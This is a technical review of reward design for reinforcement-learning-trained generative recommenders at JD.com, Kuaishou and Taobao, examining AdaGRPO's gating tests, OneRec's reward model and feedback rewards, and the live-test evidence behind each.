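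r̃ = r̂ − λ₁ × uncertainty + λ₂ × (H − log N)

where N is the number of items and H is the entropy of the old recommender's choices in the current situation. H is high if the log shows that the old system followed the same recent videos with many different ones, and low if it nearly always showed the same few. The software estimates it by counting what came next in the logs. The extra term therefore rewards the policy for reaching situations in which the old system showed a wide variety of videos.

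The gain in total reward depends heavily on how the simulated users behave. They left because of repetition, so a method that reduces repetition was bound to score well. When Gao and colleagues made the users much more tolerant of repetition, other methods did better than DORL. On a second Kuaishou dataset, the total reward rose only from 10.9 to 11.9.

Logs from Kuaishou and a music service give some evidence that real users dislike repetition. People who saw more repeated categories or artists in a day were less likely to return the next day. This held in nearly all groups of users with similar levels of activity. The correlation may not be causal, since people who are losing interest may also watch or listen more narrowly.

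DORL's extra term can't fix the recommenders in the GRPO experiments, because it depends on the situation and not on the item chosen. It affects the policy only through later steps, by raising the long-term reward of videos that lead to more varied situations. When each recommendation is a separate decision, the term adds the same amount to every item's reward, and GRPO removes it by subtracting the group average. In that setting, a developer who penalises uncertainty to keep the policy away from overrated obscure items needs another way to stop it from drifting towards bestsellers.

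## A store's ranking model as reward: the JD.com study

SASRec, which supplied the collaborative scores in the previous experiments, uses only which products people bought and in what order. Large online shops already run a scorer that uses much more information, the model that decides which products a shopper finally sees. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) reports using such a model as the reward at JD.com, a large Chinese online store. Ordinary GRPO made the recommendations slightly worse. The paper's own method, AdaGRPO, applies the reward only where two tests suggest it will help, and it improved the recommendations. Missing controls make it hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the tests.

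### Why reward one model with another

A large shop recommends products in two stages. The recall stage picks thousands of candidates from a catalogue that may hold billions of products. It mainly needs to avoid missing relevant products, so the order of the candidates matters less. The ranking stage then scores them with a heavier model that also uses details such as the shopper's past responses to a product and current activity.

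JD.com's recall model in this study is a generative recommender with semantic IDs. Similar products share codes, which helps the model cover rarely bought items but makes it harder to choose between two similar tents. The ranking model has separate parameters for each product and is better at such choices. Rewarding the recall model for candidates that the ranking model scores highly might teach it some of this ability.

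Using a ranker's scores as the reward also avoids the sparsity of a reward for matching the logged item. In the failed GRPO runs of *Exploring Forum Post Retrieval with Generative Modeling*, about 95% of groups contained no learning signal. The *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* (2026), on a recommender for the shopping site Taobao, notes that the ranker controls what shoppers see, so a reward from any other source may not match how candidates perform in the live system.

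Xu and colleagues used the part of JD.com's ranker that predicts clicks, which had an AUC of about 0.76. Google's *ROC and AUC* explains that AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect model gets 1. The ranker would therefore score a product that a shopper clicked above one that a shopper ignored about 76% of the time. It probably does worse at sorting the recall model's candidates, because those all suit the same shopper.

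### Re-sorting the candidates by reward

Before training anything, Xu and colleagues tested whether the ranker's scores contained information that the policy's probabilities lacked. For each held-out case, the policy generated 50 or 128 candidates. The researchers sorted these once by the policy's probabilities and once by the ranker's scores, then compared the position of the true item, the one the shopper chose next, in the two orderings.

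Re-sorting the candidates with the ranker hardly changed the true item's average position. Among 50 candidates the item moved up by 0.48 places, from 15.79 to 15.31, and among 128 it moved down by 0.28. But the effect varied widely between cases. Xu and colleagues call a case hard if the policy put the true item outside the top third of the candidates. In hard cases the ranker moved it up by 11.4 places among 50 and by 30.8 among 128.

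| | Share of cases (50) | Places gained (50) | Share of cases (128) | Places gained (128) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cases | 100% | 0.48 | 100% | −0.28 |
| Hard cases | 42.2% | 11.41 | 33.9% | 30.77 |
| Easy cases (calculated from the rows above) | 57.8% | −7.5 | 66.1% | −16.2 |
| Hard cases where the ranker separates the true item from distractors | 11.6% | 23.24 | 13.4% | 59.93 |

The paper describes the ranker's effect on easy cases as near zero or negative. The reported averages imply that it was clearly negative, with the true item falling from about 5th place to 13th among 50 candidates.

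Part of this contrast comes from selecting cases where the policy ranked the true item low, because almost any other order would rank it higher. A random order would put it near the middle, an improvement of about 5 places among 50 candidates and 13 among 128. The ranker did better than that, so it does add information in hard cases, but only somewhat more than half of the improvement is evidence of this. The last row is even less informative, because it includes only cases where the ranker put the true item in the top third and the policy didn't, so the ranker was certain to improve on the policy.

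The policy's top 50 contain the true item in only about 24% of test cases. Xu and colleagues also don't say whether their averages exclude the other cases or include them after adding the missing item to the list.

### Two ways the reward misleads

In easy cases the policy already ranks the true item near the top, and the other candidates tend to be good too. The ranker gives them nearly equal scores, so the differences are mostly noise. Xu and colleagues write that GRPO's advantages then shrink towards zero, but dividing by the group's standard deviation usually prevents this. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) warns that the division can amplify the least trustworthy samples. Because the true item is already near the top, a noisy update can lower its rank much more than raise it.

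Exposure bias in the ranker's training data causes some of the hard cases. Suppose a shopper's next purchase is a newly listed fishing reel that few people have seen. The ranker has little feedback on the reel and plenty on a bestselling phone charger, so it scores the charger higher. GRPO then makes the policy more likely to recommend the charger and, if the policy also sampled the reel, may make it less likely to recommend the reel.

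If a developer can adjust only the overall strength of the reward, fixing one of these problems makes the other worse. A stronger reward helps where the policy performs poorly but the ranker doesn't, and it does more harm everywhere else.

### Training on the reward alone

Xu and colleagues trained the recall model for 2,500 steps on about 175,000 shopping histories from one week and tested it on the following two weeks. The policy sampled 50 candidates for each history. Their GRPO objective has PPO's clipped ratio but no KL penalty.

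When the ranker's score was the only training signal, the predicted click score of the first recommendation rose from 0.123 to 0.140, but the recommendations got worse. HR@10 fell from 11.01% to 10.39%, and HR@50 from 24.44% to 22.49%. The share of invalid outputs (code sequences that belong to no product) rose from 0.08% to 0.89%. Xu and colleagues call this a collapse, but it is much milder than PPO's result on MovieLens 1M.

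Reward hacking may not explain all of the damage. A second run added a supervised loss for predicting the logged next item, with a fixed weight on the GRPO loss. It kept HR@10 at 11.06% and finished with a click score of 0.163, higher than the reward-only run's. If the reward-only run had simply become better at exploiting the ranker, it would have had the higher score. It probably also lost some general competence, as its invalid outputs suggest.

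When Xu and colleagues enlarged the training set under ordinary GRPO, HR@10 dropped sharply as the policy exploited the ranker's errors, and they are still working on a fix. Training on several months of data also lowered the hit rate, which they attribute to changes in shoppers' interests and the catalogue. They therefore limited the study to one week of data, whereas supervised training on the same platform uses around 100 million histories.

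In the gold-reward experiment, more data helped because it made the reward model more accurate. At JD.com the ranker stayed the same, and the extra histories gave the policy more opportunities to optimise against it, which probably had a similar effect to training for longer.

### Two tests before the reward counts

AdaGRPO keeps the supervised loss for every case and switches the GRPO loss on or off:

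loss = supervised loss + λ × g × GRPO loss

λ is a fixed weight, and g is 1 if the case passes both tests and 0 otherwise. Xu and colleagues modelled this gate on PPO's clipping, but it excludes whole training cases instead of limiting how far each token's probability should move.

Take a shopper who has been buying camping equipment and whose next purchase was a headlamp. The policy samples 50 candidates for this shopper.

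1. The difficulty test adds the headlamp to the 50 candidates and sorts all 51 by the policy's log-probability per token. If the headlamp is in the top 16, supervised training is enough and the GRPO loss stays off. Here it comes 23rd, so the case passes.
2. The reliability test needs some products that the ranker ought to score low. The software takes five candidates that the policy generated for other shoppers in the same batch, such as a rice cooker and a box of nappies.
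3. The ranker scores the 50 candidates, the headlamp and the five distractors, 56 products in all. The headlamp must be in the top 16, and all five distractors must rank below 45th. The headlamp comes 9th and the distractors come 47th, 49th, 52nd, 53rd and 56th, so the case passes again.
4. g is 1, and the model trains on both losses.

If one of the distractors had been a bestselling phone charger that the ranker put 20th, the case would have failed the test, and the model would have learned only from the logged purchase of the headlamp. A case is likely to fail when one of its distractors is a product that the ranker scores highly for everyone, so the distractors give some protection against the narrowing that SASRec's raw scores caused.

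The tests add little computation because GRPO already requires the 50 samples and their scores. They also avoid pushing the policy towards popular products, as penalties for uncertainty do. When the ranker doesn't recognise an unusual purchase, AdaGRPO doesn't use the ranker's scores but still trains on the purchase.

But the tests check the ranker on only six products, and GRPO then trains on the other 50. In the example, eight products score higher than the headlamp. GRPO raises their probabilities the most, and the tests don't show whether those scores are right. *OxygenREC* (2025), which describes another recommender at JD.com, checks individual candidates. If a candidate has a positive advantage but scores lower than the item the shopper chose, its advantage is set to zero. This stops the policy from moving towards mediocre candidates, but it wouldn't affect the eight products above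 the headlamp either. With this rule and a smoother alternative to clipping, HR@10 on one JD.com page was 65.95%, compared with 62.15% for GRPO. The experiment changed both at once, so the effect of the rule alone is unknown.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) scales down doubtful rewards instead of switching them off, based on uncertainty in both the reward model and the human judgements behind it. AdaGRPO needs no estimate of uncertainty because it checks the ranker against the shopper's actual choice. It therefore works only on histories with a known next item.

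### What the tests added

These were the results at the end of training:

| | HR@10 | HR@50 | Invalid outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reward training | 11.01% | 24.44% | 0.08% |
| GRPO alone | 10.39% | 22.49% | 0.89% |
| GRPO plus supervised loss, fixed mixture | 11.06% | 24.14% | 0.59% |
| AdaGRPO, difficulty test only | 11.48% | 25.12% | 0.31% |
| AdaGRPO, both tests | 11.63% | 25.43% | 0.27% |

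AdaGRPO scored 0.57 percentage points higher than the fixed mixture on HR@10. The difficulty test, which identifies when the policy doesn't need the reward, accounts for 0.42 points of this gain without examining the ranker. Checking the ranker's reliability added the other 0.15. Most of the gain therefore didn't come from knowing when to trust the reward, which Xu and colleagues conclude is the central challenge.

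At its best checkpoint, AdaGRPO reached an HR@10 of 12.18% with at most 0.22% invalid outputs. By the end of training it had lost almost half of its improvement over the starting model, so it still over-optimised, but later and less severely. The other methods' best checkpoints appear only in a chart, so comparing final results is fairer.

Two further runs would have made the evidence much stronger. The first would use supervised training alone on the same week of data. The starting model hadn't had this extra training, and AdaGRPO applies the supervised loss to every case, so some of its gain may have nothing to do with the ranker. The second would open the gate at random for the same share of cases. In the re-sorting experiment only 11.6% of cases passed both tests. If the share during training was similar, AdaGRPO used far less of the reward than the fixed mixture did, and any advantage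 over the mixture may come from that rather than from how the gate chooses cases. Xu and colleagues partly address this by tuning the mixture's weight on validation data.

They also divided the test cases into five equal groups by how low the starting model ranked the true item. If the gate works as intended, the gains should be largest in the middle, where the policy is unsure but the ranker can still help. The HR@10 figures do show this pattern:

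| | Fixed mixture | AdaGRPO | Difference (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easiest fifth | 24.31% | 24.16% | −0.15 |
| Second | 12.83% | 12.90% | +0.07 |
| Third | 8.47% | 8.64% | +0.17 |
| Fourth | 5.21% | 5.38% | +0.17 |
| Hardest fifth | 2.48% | 2.49% | +0.01 |
| Average of the five | 10.66% | 10.71% | +0.05 |
| Overall result in the paper | 11.06% | 11.63% | +0.57 |

Because the groups are equal in size, their average should match the overall result. It doesn't for either method, and the gain averaged across the groups is less than a tenth of the reported overall gain. The paper's column of differences is too small by another factor of ten, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. Until someone explains the mismatch, the breakdown is weak evidence for why AdaGRPO works, and it raises some doubt about the size of the gain.

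### The live tests

JD.com tested the fixed mixture on live shoppers from 1 to 15 March and AdaGRPO from 24 to 31 March, each against the production system then in use.

| | Fixed mixture | AdaGRPO |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Product page views ("effective" views) | +0.09% | +0.43%* |
| User click-through rate | −0.09% | +0.27%* |
| Time spent | +0.01% | +0.23%* |
| Product categories shown | +0.14%* | +0.25%* |
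| Product categories clicked | +0.16%* | +0.28%* |

An asterisk marks a statistically significant change (p < 0.05). AdaGRPO improved on its control, but Xu and colleagues warn against comparing the two columns directly, because the tests ran in different weeks against different controls. The fixed mixture had raised the ranker's scores considerably offline, but shoppers barely responded to it.

The rise in categories suggests that AdaGRPO didn't narrow what shoppers saw, but this measure is too coarse to show whether shoppers with similar interests were now getting the same few products within each category.

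### Other shops that use a ranker as reward

Several other teams have reported gains with similar rewards, and they also limited what the reward could do. *GenRec* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by much of the same JD.com team. A preference model scores each candidate, but a candidate that fails a relevance check gets zero, and products the shopper clicked or bought get the highest score in the group. The team trained the recommender with a variant of GRPO plus a supervised loss. HR@50 rose from 71.9% to 74.4% with the relevance check but fell to 70.2% without it. In a month of live testing, most of the improvement over the existing system came from supervised training, which alone raised clicks by 8.5% and transactions by 7.3%. Adding reinforcement learning brought those gains to 9.5% and 8.7%.

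During this stage, the Taobao recommender in the *RecGPT-V3 Technical Report* writes short descriptions of what a shopper may want, and a separate system finds matching products. The reward is the average of the ranker's 100 highest scores among those products, and it counts only if the descriptions pass thresholds for quality, diversity and length. GRPO with this reward raised the share of cases in which the top 30 predictions included a category the shopper later clicked, from 34.6% to 36.9%. The ranker may be safer here because one overrated product makes little difference to an average of 100 scores, and because the model can't name that product itself.

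*OneMall* (2026), on the shopping service of the video app Kuaishou, reports that GRPO raised click-through rate, purchase rate and revenue in an offline comparison. But the ranker predicts these same quantities, and the reward is their weighted sum, so the comparison shows only that training raised the proxy score. The paper also reports that giving the reward too much weight made the model less accurate and produced more invalid outputs.

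### OxygenREC-v2: training without the ranker

In July 2026, another group at JD.com decided to stop using the ranker as a reward. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give two reasons in *OxygenREC-v2*. First, using the ranker to score outputs unlike those in its logs risks reward hacking. Second, their previous system combined the ranker's score with rewards for valid format, relevance and diversity, and these conflicted and needed careful weighting.

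They trace both problems to the recommender never learning which kind of response to aim for. Clicked and purchased products looked the same in its training data, and only the ranker distinguished between them. OxygenREC-v2 therefore receives an extra input that specifies a click, an addition to the cart or an order. During training, this input is what the shopper did, and in use it is the goal of the page. Purchases also get more weight in the supervised loss. For products that shoppers later ordered, the extra input raised HR@512 from 49.7% to 53.0%.

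The next stage uses a computed reward and does not use PPO or GRPO. The model generates several outputs, and the reward gives each output credit for every code that matches the logged product. Earlier codes, which determine the broad category, receive more credit. If each code counted half as much as the one before, an output with the first two of three codes right would score 0.86 out of 1. Training uses only the best output in the group and makes the model more likely to produce it, in proportion to its score. Partial credit makes this reward less sparse than one that requires an exact match.

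The model also learns from a "teacher", a copy of itself that is given up to two products the shopper will later click, add to the cart or buy. This information isn't available to the real system. Where the teacher is confident about the next code, the recommender moves towards the teacher's prediction. Where the teacher is very uncertain, the recommender learns to keep several codes as options. As with AdaGRPO, selective training helped. Applying each kind of lesson to 20% of the positions gave the best HR@1, 5.64%, compared with 5.42% when both were applied at every position.

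The next table compares the finished system with two alternatives. Recall@512 is the share of the products a shopper responded to that appear among the top 512 candidates.

| | HR@1 | HR@512 | Recall@512 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Previous model before post-training | 4.62% | 43.24% | 34.95% |
| Previous model with the ranker as reward | 5.54% | 43.09% | 36.24% |
| OxygenREC-v2, supervised training only | 5.52% | 43.65% | 36.20% |
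| OxygenREC-v2, complete | 5.64% | 44.14% | 36.39% |

The ranker reward did no serious harm here. It improved the top of the list and slightly lowered HR@512, a much weaker version of the pattern Chen and colleagues saw with GRPO. On HR@1, the complete OxygenREC-v2 beat the model trained with the ranker reward by only about 100 of the 102,400 test cases. Its advantage at 512 candidates is clearer, but the two models also differ in their earlier training, so we can't attribute this gap to the reward alone.

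Supervised training accounts for 0.90 of the 1.02-point improvement in HR@1, and the match reward accounts for the remaining 0.12. This adds to the doubt about AdaGRPO, which lacks a breakdown like this. The match reward left HR@512 unchanged, and the teacher then raised it by about half a point. The match reward never penalises a losing candidate, which may be why it avoided the losses deep in the list that Chen and colleagues traced to negative advantages.

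JD.com tested OxygenREC-v2 on six parts of its app. Five of the tests covered only the changes to the earlier training, and in those the rate at which users clicked and bought rose by 1.6% to 4.4%. The sixth was the only live test of the new reward and the teacher. In that test, the value of goods sold rose by 4.3%, which was barely significant (p = 0.048), and the rate of clicking and buying rose by 0.6%, which was not statistically significant.

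## Reward models and live feedback in a video app: Kuaishou's OneRec

Most of JD.com's reward-trained recommenders had one live test each. Kuaishou has published many more live tests for OneRec, the generative recommender behind part of its short-video feed, and they show how users responded as its developers changed the reward. A learned reward helped, but it seems to have helped most when used to pick among finished candidates at serving time. A later version of OneRec replaced it with rewards computed from what users watched.

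The first version, from February 2025, used DPO on lists that a reward model had marked as best and worst. In a live test, the model without DPO raised total watch time by 1.21% over Kuaishou's existing system, and adding DPO brought the gain to 1.68%. Deng and colleagues acknowledged that the model did less well on interactions such as likes. *OneRec Technical Report* (Zhou, Deng and colleagues, June 2025) described a version with a broader reward and a training algorithm based on GRPO, which is itself based on PPO.

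### The preference score

The new reward model predicts how a user will respond to a video, for example by clicking, watching for a long time or pressing "like". It has a separate branch for each response. A final set of layers reads all the branches and produces one number between 0 and 1, the preference score p. Its loss is a weighted sum of binary cross-entropies, one for each response k with weight wₖ, all computed from the same p. One number has to fit all the labels, so it ends up as a compromise. If the user would give response k with probability qₖ, the loss is lowest at

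p = Σ wₖ qₖ / Σ wₖ

Suppose there are only two responses, a long view with probability 0.5 and a like with probability 0.04, and a like has twice the weight of a long view. The ideal score is (0.5 + 2 × 0.04) / 3 = 0.19.

Zhou and colleagues introduced the score to replace a formula with hand-set weights, which they considered inaccurate and impersonal. But developers still choose the weights in this loss, and a perfectly trained model would apply the same ones to every user. The definition of a good recommendation is therefore the same for everyone, even though the predictions are personal.

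### Early clipping, and supervised training in place of a KL penalty

OneRec trains continuously on Kuaishou's live data. In supervised training, the model learns to predict videos from the logs, excluding the half of sessions with the shortest playing time. It also generates 512 video recommendations for each user in a random 1% sample of this data. The reward model scores them, and each video's advantage is its score relative to the group, as in GRPO.

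PPO's clipping does not limit the update when a video has a negative advantage but its probability has risen since sampling, so the downward push on that probability grows with the probability ratio. If the policy gave a video a probability of 0.001 at sampling and now gives it 0.005, the ratio is 5 and the update is five times as strong as it would have been at first. Much larger ratios can make training unstable.

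Zhou and colleagues therefore replace the old probability in the ratio with

π′_old = max( π_old, π / (1 + ε + δ) )

where the software treats the π on the right as a constant. The ratio can then never exceed 1 + ε + δ. They set δ to 0.1, so with InstructGPT's ε of 0.2 the limit would be 1.3. The video in the example still becomes less likely, but the update is only about a quarter as strong. Videos with positive advantages follow the usual clipping rule. They call the method Early Clipped GRPO (ECPO).

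Zhou and colleagues removed the KL penalty from ECPO because supervised training runs at the same time and keeps the model stable. A KL penalty ties the policy to a fixed model, whereas the supervised loss pulls it towards what users have recently watched, so the policy can follow changing tastes. As at JD.com, supervised training also helps the model keep its ability to predict the next item.

### Longer viewing, fewer videos

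To find good settings, Zhou and colleagues first used a simpler reward, the predicted probability that a user will view the video. They tested the results on live users, varying the number of generated candidates. The live figures are changes relative to Kuaishou's older multi-stage system. App stay time is the total time people spend in the app.

| Candidates | Reinforcement learning | Predicted viewing | App stay time | Watch time | Videos viewed |
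| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | no | 0.198 | −0.10% | +1.62% | −4.18% |
| 32 | yes | 0.214 | +0.39% | +3.17% | −9.87% |
| 128 | no | 0.224 | +1.11% | +4.61% | −12.75% |
| 128 | yes | 0.239 | +1.49% | +5.22% | −15.06% |
| 512 | no | 0.244 | +1.66% | +6.32% | −15.54% |
| 512 | yes | 0.249 | +1.75% | +5.88% | −13.88% |

Reinforcement learning raised stay time at every number of candidates tested, but people viewed fewer videos with 32 or 128 candidates. Zhou and colleagues warn that such a gain in stay time doesn't necessarily mean better recommendations.

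The number of candidates affected stay time more than reinforcement learning did. Without reinforcement learning, increasing the candidates from 32 to 512 raised stay time by 1.76 points. Reinforcement learning added 0.49 points with 32 candidates and 0.09 with 512. A larger pool is mainly useful if the system then picks the best videos from it, so these tests probably selected videos by predicted viewing. If so, training on a score and selecting by it are partly substitutes, because training moves high-scoring videos towards the top, where a smaller pool already includes them.

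A higher proxy score didn't reliably mean a better live result. When the training candidates came from the current policy instead of the pre-trained model, predicted viewing rose by 5.6%, but stay time rose by only 0.04%, below the 0.1% that Kuaishou counts as statistically significant. Zhou and colleagues call this slight reward hacking and blame the definition of the reward. Watch time rose by 0.8% in the same test, so people watched more, as the reward model predicted, but spent hardly any more time in the app. The problem was probably the choice of target more than the accuracy of the predictions. By contrast, generating the candidates by beam search, which keeps the most probable code sequences, raised predicted viewing by only 1.5% over random sampling but raised stay time by 0.6%.

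Using the preference score as the reward removed the conflict between viewing time and the number of videos viewed. Compared with OneRec without this reward, stay time rose by 0.26% on the main app and 0.22% on Kuaishou Lite, a second version of the app. Watch time rose by 0.21% and 0.71%, and videos viewed by 0.17% and 0.35%. The gains in stay time are smaller than most of those with predicted viewing as the reward, but views rose as well. A score that combines several responses probably gives the model less reward for videos that do well on only one of them.

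### Invalid codes and viral reposts

Each video is represented by three codes, and each code has 8,192 possible values. That gives about 550 billion combinations, far more than Kuaishou has videos. The pre-trained model had learned to avoid most of the unused combinations, but after reinforcement learning fewer than half of its outputs corresponded to a real video.

Zhou and colleagues attribute this to negative advantages. When training lowers the probability of one video's codes, most of the freed probability goes to codes that were already probable. After many such updates, other valid codes become about as improbable as invalid ones, so the model can no longer distinguish the two.

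OneRec reduced invalid outputs by adding a reward for valid ones. It picks 5 of 128 candidates at random, gives the valid ones an advantage of 1 and ignores the invalid ones, since penalising them would make the problem worse. The share of valid outputs rose to 95%, and in live use stay time rose by 0.13% and watch time by 0.30%. When OneRec checked the five most probable candidates instead, those five soon became 100% valid, but the valid share among all 128 rose and then fell because the model had learned to produce valid outputs only where the reward applied.

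OneRec also increased the exposure of viral content farms, accounts that mostly repost and re-cut existing videos. Zhou and colleagues set a target share for such videos and multiplied their preference scores by a factor below 1 whenever their share exceeded the target. This cut their exposure by 9.59% and left watch time and stay time stable. The developers could make this correction because they had noticed the problem and could identify the videos.

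### Selecting with the reward model at serving time

In the main live test, 5% of traffic went to the new system for a week. One group of users got the trained model's own choices, while for another group the reward model also selected among the generated videos.

| | Main app: model alone | Main app: with selection | Lite: model alone | Lite: with selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| App stay time | +0.01% | +0.54% | +0.06% | +1.24% |
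| Watch time | +0.07% | +1.98% | +0.05% | +3.28% |
| Videos viewed | +1.98% | +2.52% | +2.40% | +3.39% |
| Likes | −2.00% | +2.43% | −2.64% | +1.49% |
| Follows | −2.88% | +3.24% | −2.75% | +2.28% |
| Comments | −1.56% | +5.27% | −2.23% | +3.20% |

The model alone matched the older system on stay time and did worse on likes, follows and comments. With selection, it beat the older system on all four. Because selection helped even after the policy had trained on the reward model's scores, the policy had evidently learned only part of the information in them.

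There are good reasons to expect this. Training used the scores of 1% of users to update a network that serves everyone, while selection can use the reward model's prediction for each user at the moment of the request. Selection also limits the harm from the reward model's errors. It still favours videos whose scores are too high by chance, but it can choose only from the videos the policy proposes, and choosing one doesn't make the policy propose it more often.

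The test had no group that used selection without reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that training on the reward was useless. The earlier results with 512 candidates suggest that the difference between selection with and without reinforcement learning would have been small, although the preference score may have behaved differently from predicted viewing.

The comparison also overstates OneRec's advantage. At busy times, Kuaishou's older system served recommendations stored from earlier requests, and OneRec replaced part of this traffic with fresh ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a group in which the older system always computed fresh recommendations. Compared with that group, OneRec with selection raised stay time by 0.20% on the main app and 0.55% on Lite, less than half of the original gains, and likes on Lite fell by 1.71%. If the result for the model alone dropped by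 the same number of percentage points, its stay time would have been about 0.3% below the older system's on the main app and 0.6% below on Lite.

Zhou and colleagues present OneRec as a single model that replaces the usual sequence of retrieval and ranking, but its best version still generates candidates with one model and chooses among them with another.

### Rewards from what users watched

Two months later, in *OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave two reasons for moving away from the reward model. Generating and scoring extra videos took so much compute that it limited training to 1% of users, and the policy could exploit the reward model's errors. OneRec by then handled a quarter of Kuaishou's traffic, so it received plenty of real feedback on its own recommendations.

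The new reward relies mainly on playing time, which every video produces. Raw playing time would favour long videos, so the software compares each video with others of similar length in the user's history. It groups lengths into ranges that widen exponentially, such as 16 to 32 seconds or 512 to 1,024 seconds. A video's score is the share of the user's earlier videos in that range with equal or shorter playing time.

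Suppose someone watches 20 seconds of a 25-second clip and 60 seconds of a ten-minute video. If they watched three quarters of their earlier short clips for 20 seconds or less, the clip scores 0.75. If they watched a quarter of their earlier long videos for a minute or less, the long video scores 0.25, although they watched it for three times as long as the clip.

Videos in the top quarter of a training batch get an advantage of 1, and videos the user marked with "dislike" get −1. The software ignores the rest and uses no value model or group average.

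The training algorithm, Gradient-Bounded Policy Optimization (GBPO), keeps PPO's probability ratio but drops clipping. Many of the logged videos came from Kuaishou's older system, and the probability that it would show them is unknown. For these videos, the developers use OneRec's current probability as the old one, so the ratio is always 1. The gradient for a well-watched video is then ∇log π, as in behaviour cloning. Learning from the positive examples among these videos therefore amounts to supervised training on those people watched longest relative to their length. This closely resembles the reward-weighted training that worked best in the Netflix study.

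GBPO handles dislikes differently. The ordinary gradient for making a code less likely is proportional to 1/π, where π is the code's probability, so it is largest when the code is already unlikely. At a probability of 0.001, this factor is 1,000. GBPO replaces it with 1/(1 − π), which is about 1.001, so the code gets only a small update. Clipping couldn't have solved this problem, because it has no effect when the ratio is 1.

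Training on feedback to OneRec's own recommendations improved the results. In live tests against the first OneRec system, training only on videos from the older recommender raised stay time by 0.17% on the main app but lowered views by 0.9% and comments by 5.0%. Training on about the same amount of data, but with OneRec's own recommendations included, raised stay time by 0.23%, views by 0.7% and comments by 6.4%. The pattern was the same on Lite. Ziegler and colleagues saw a similar benefit in summarisation when they collected new labels on the policy's own outputs.

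### Reward model against real feedback

The OneRec-V2 team then compared three versions of the new model on live users: one trained with the reward model, one trained with user feedback, and a hybrid trained with both. All figures are changes from the first OneRec system.

| | Main app: reward model | Main app: feedback | Main app: hybrid | Lite: reward model | Lite: feedback | Lite: hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
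| App stay time | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% | +0.16% | +0.21% | +0.21% |
| Watch time | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.12% | +0.50% | +0.17% | −0.40% |
| Videos viewed | +0.51% | +0.65% | +0.65% | +0.46% | +0.06% | +0.08% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% | +7.8% | +4.0% | +6.3% |
| Follows | +7.3% | +2.0% | +8.5% | +12.2% | +4.4% | +11.7% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% | +11.3% | +4.0% | +7.0% |
| Saves | +1.9% | +1.4% | +9.7% | +4.5% | +1.7% | +3.5% |
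| Shares | +12.0% | +0.8% | +5.3% | +15.9% | +7.7% | +6.7% |

Real feedback came out ahead on stay time by 0.03 points on the main app and 0.05 on Lite, but these margins are too small to mean much. The feedback version has the same settings as the version in the previous test that included OneRec's own recommendations, which raised stay time by 0.23% and 0.35%. The two tests of the same method therefore differed by 0.07 and 0.14 points, more than the supposed advantage of real feedback.

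The reward model's lead on likes, follows and comments is much larger, and it holds in both feedback tests. OneRec-V2 attributes this to the reward model combining many kinds of response, while the feedback reward is mostly based on playing time. The comparison is therefore as much between two goals as between predicted and real feedback. A fairer test would have rewarded actual likes and comments too, although these are rare.

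The hybrid kept most of the reward model's gains in likes and follows, and its stay time fell between those of the other two, but its watch time was the lowest of the three on both apps. The deployed version of OneRec-V2 used only real feedback, to keep the system simple.

### Watch time is also a proxy

The OneRec-V2 team says that defining rewards by user feedback "can avoid the issue of reward hacking". Like the Netflix researchers' supervised method, this does prevent the recommender from exploiting a reward model's errors, because every reward is for a video that a person saw.

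But playing time is a proxy for satisfaction, and the dislike button corrects for this only when people press it. Comparing videos of similar length removes one known bias but leaves others. There was a hint of the problem in the tests. When OneRec-V2 trained on real feedback from the older recommender's videos, people watched for longer but viewed fewer videos and commented less. Training on predicted viewing had produced a similar trade-off between watch time and views, but the result with real feedback shows that this can happen without a faulty reward model.

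The deployed OneRec-V2 raised stay time by 0.47% on the main app and 0.74% on Lite, compared with the first OneRec system. A measure of seven-day user retention rose by 0.07% and 0.03%. That measure wasn't part of the reward, so its rise is some evidence that the extra viewing didn't drive users away, at least within a week. The new model also had a different architecture and used a longer history, so the gains can't all be attributed to the reward.

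A further test sent all of a group's requests to OneRec-V2. Likes, follows, comments and shares rose by 13% to 31%, but views of newly uploaded videos fell by 44.7% on the main app and 36.7% on Lite. "Cluster density", apparently a measure of how closely recommendations bunch together, rose by 11.7% and 7.9%. The team calls these trends concerning. It doesn't identify the cause, but rewards from live feedback may well contribute, because a video that nobody has seen has no feedback. A reward model can still score a new video, even if the score is unreliable.

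### What later Kuaishou systems changed

*OneSearch-V2* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar change in Kuaishou's shopping search. It dropped a separately trained reward model and built the reward from a product's click rate, a bonus if the shopper clicked or bought it, and a relevance grade from 0 to 3. The grade comes from Kuaishou's existing relevance system, so the reward still depends partly on another system's output.

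Their algorithm is a GRPO variant without clipping. It gives each of a product's five codes its own advantage and reduces the update for later codes when the earlier ones are wrong. If the first codes point to the wrong kind of product, learning which colour to pick is of little use.

In offline tests, the new rewards did better than the old reward system on purchases (HR@10 of 22.7% against 22.2%) but worse on clicks (25.0% against 25.4%). The final version applies DPO to logged behaviour before using the new rewards, and it scored 23.1% on purchases and 25.7% on clicks. In live tests against the previous search system, a version without the new preference training raised orders by 1.57%, and the complete version raised them by 2.11%. When people rated 3,200 pairs of queries and products, relevance improved by 1.01% without this training and 1.65% with it. These ratings are useful evidence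 because they don't depend on clicks.

Developers who can edit a reward can also easily use it for other purposes. During a shopping festival in March, they added a point to the relevance grade of products from new merchants, which moved those products up the results but meant that their grades no longer measured relevance alone.

The *OneReason Technical Report* (2026) describes a recommender that writes out its reasoning first and is trained using GRPO with a computed reward. A video or product earns a reward only if it matches one of the user's recorded choices. The software multiplies that reward by a diversity factor, which is higher when the items generated from the same reasoning start with many different codes. Most samples miss, so the developers also give misses less weight. Without this, training was more likely to collapse into invalid codes, as in the first OneRec tests. GRPO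 still concentrated on a small set of items. Further supervised training on the successful outputs helped most when the test counted longer lists.

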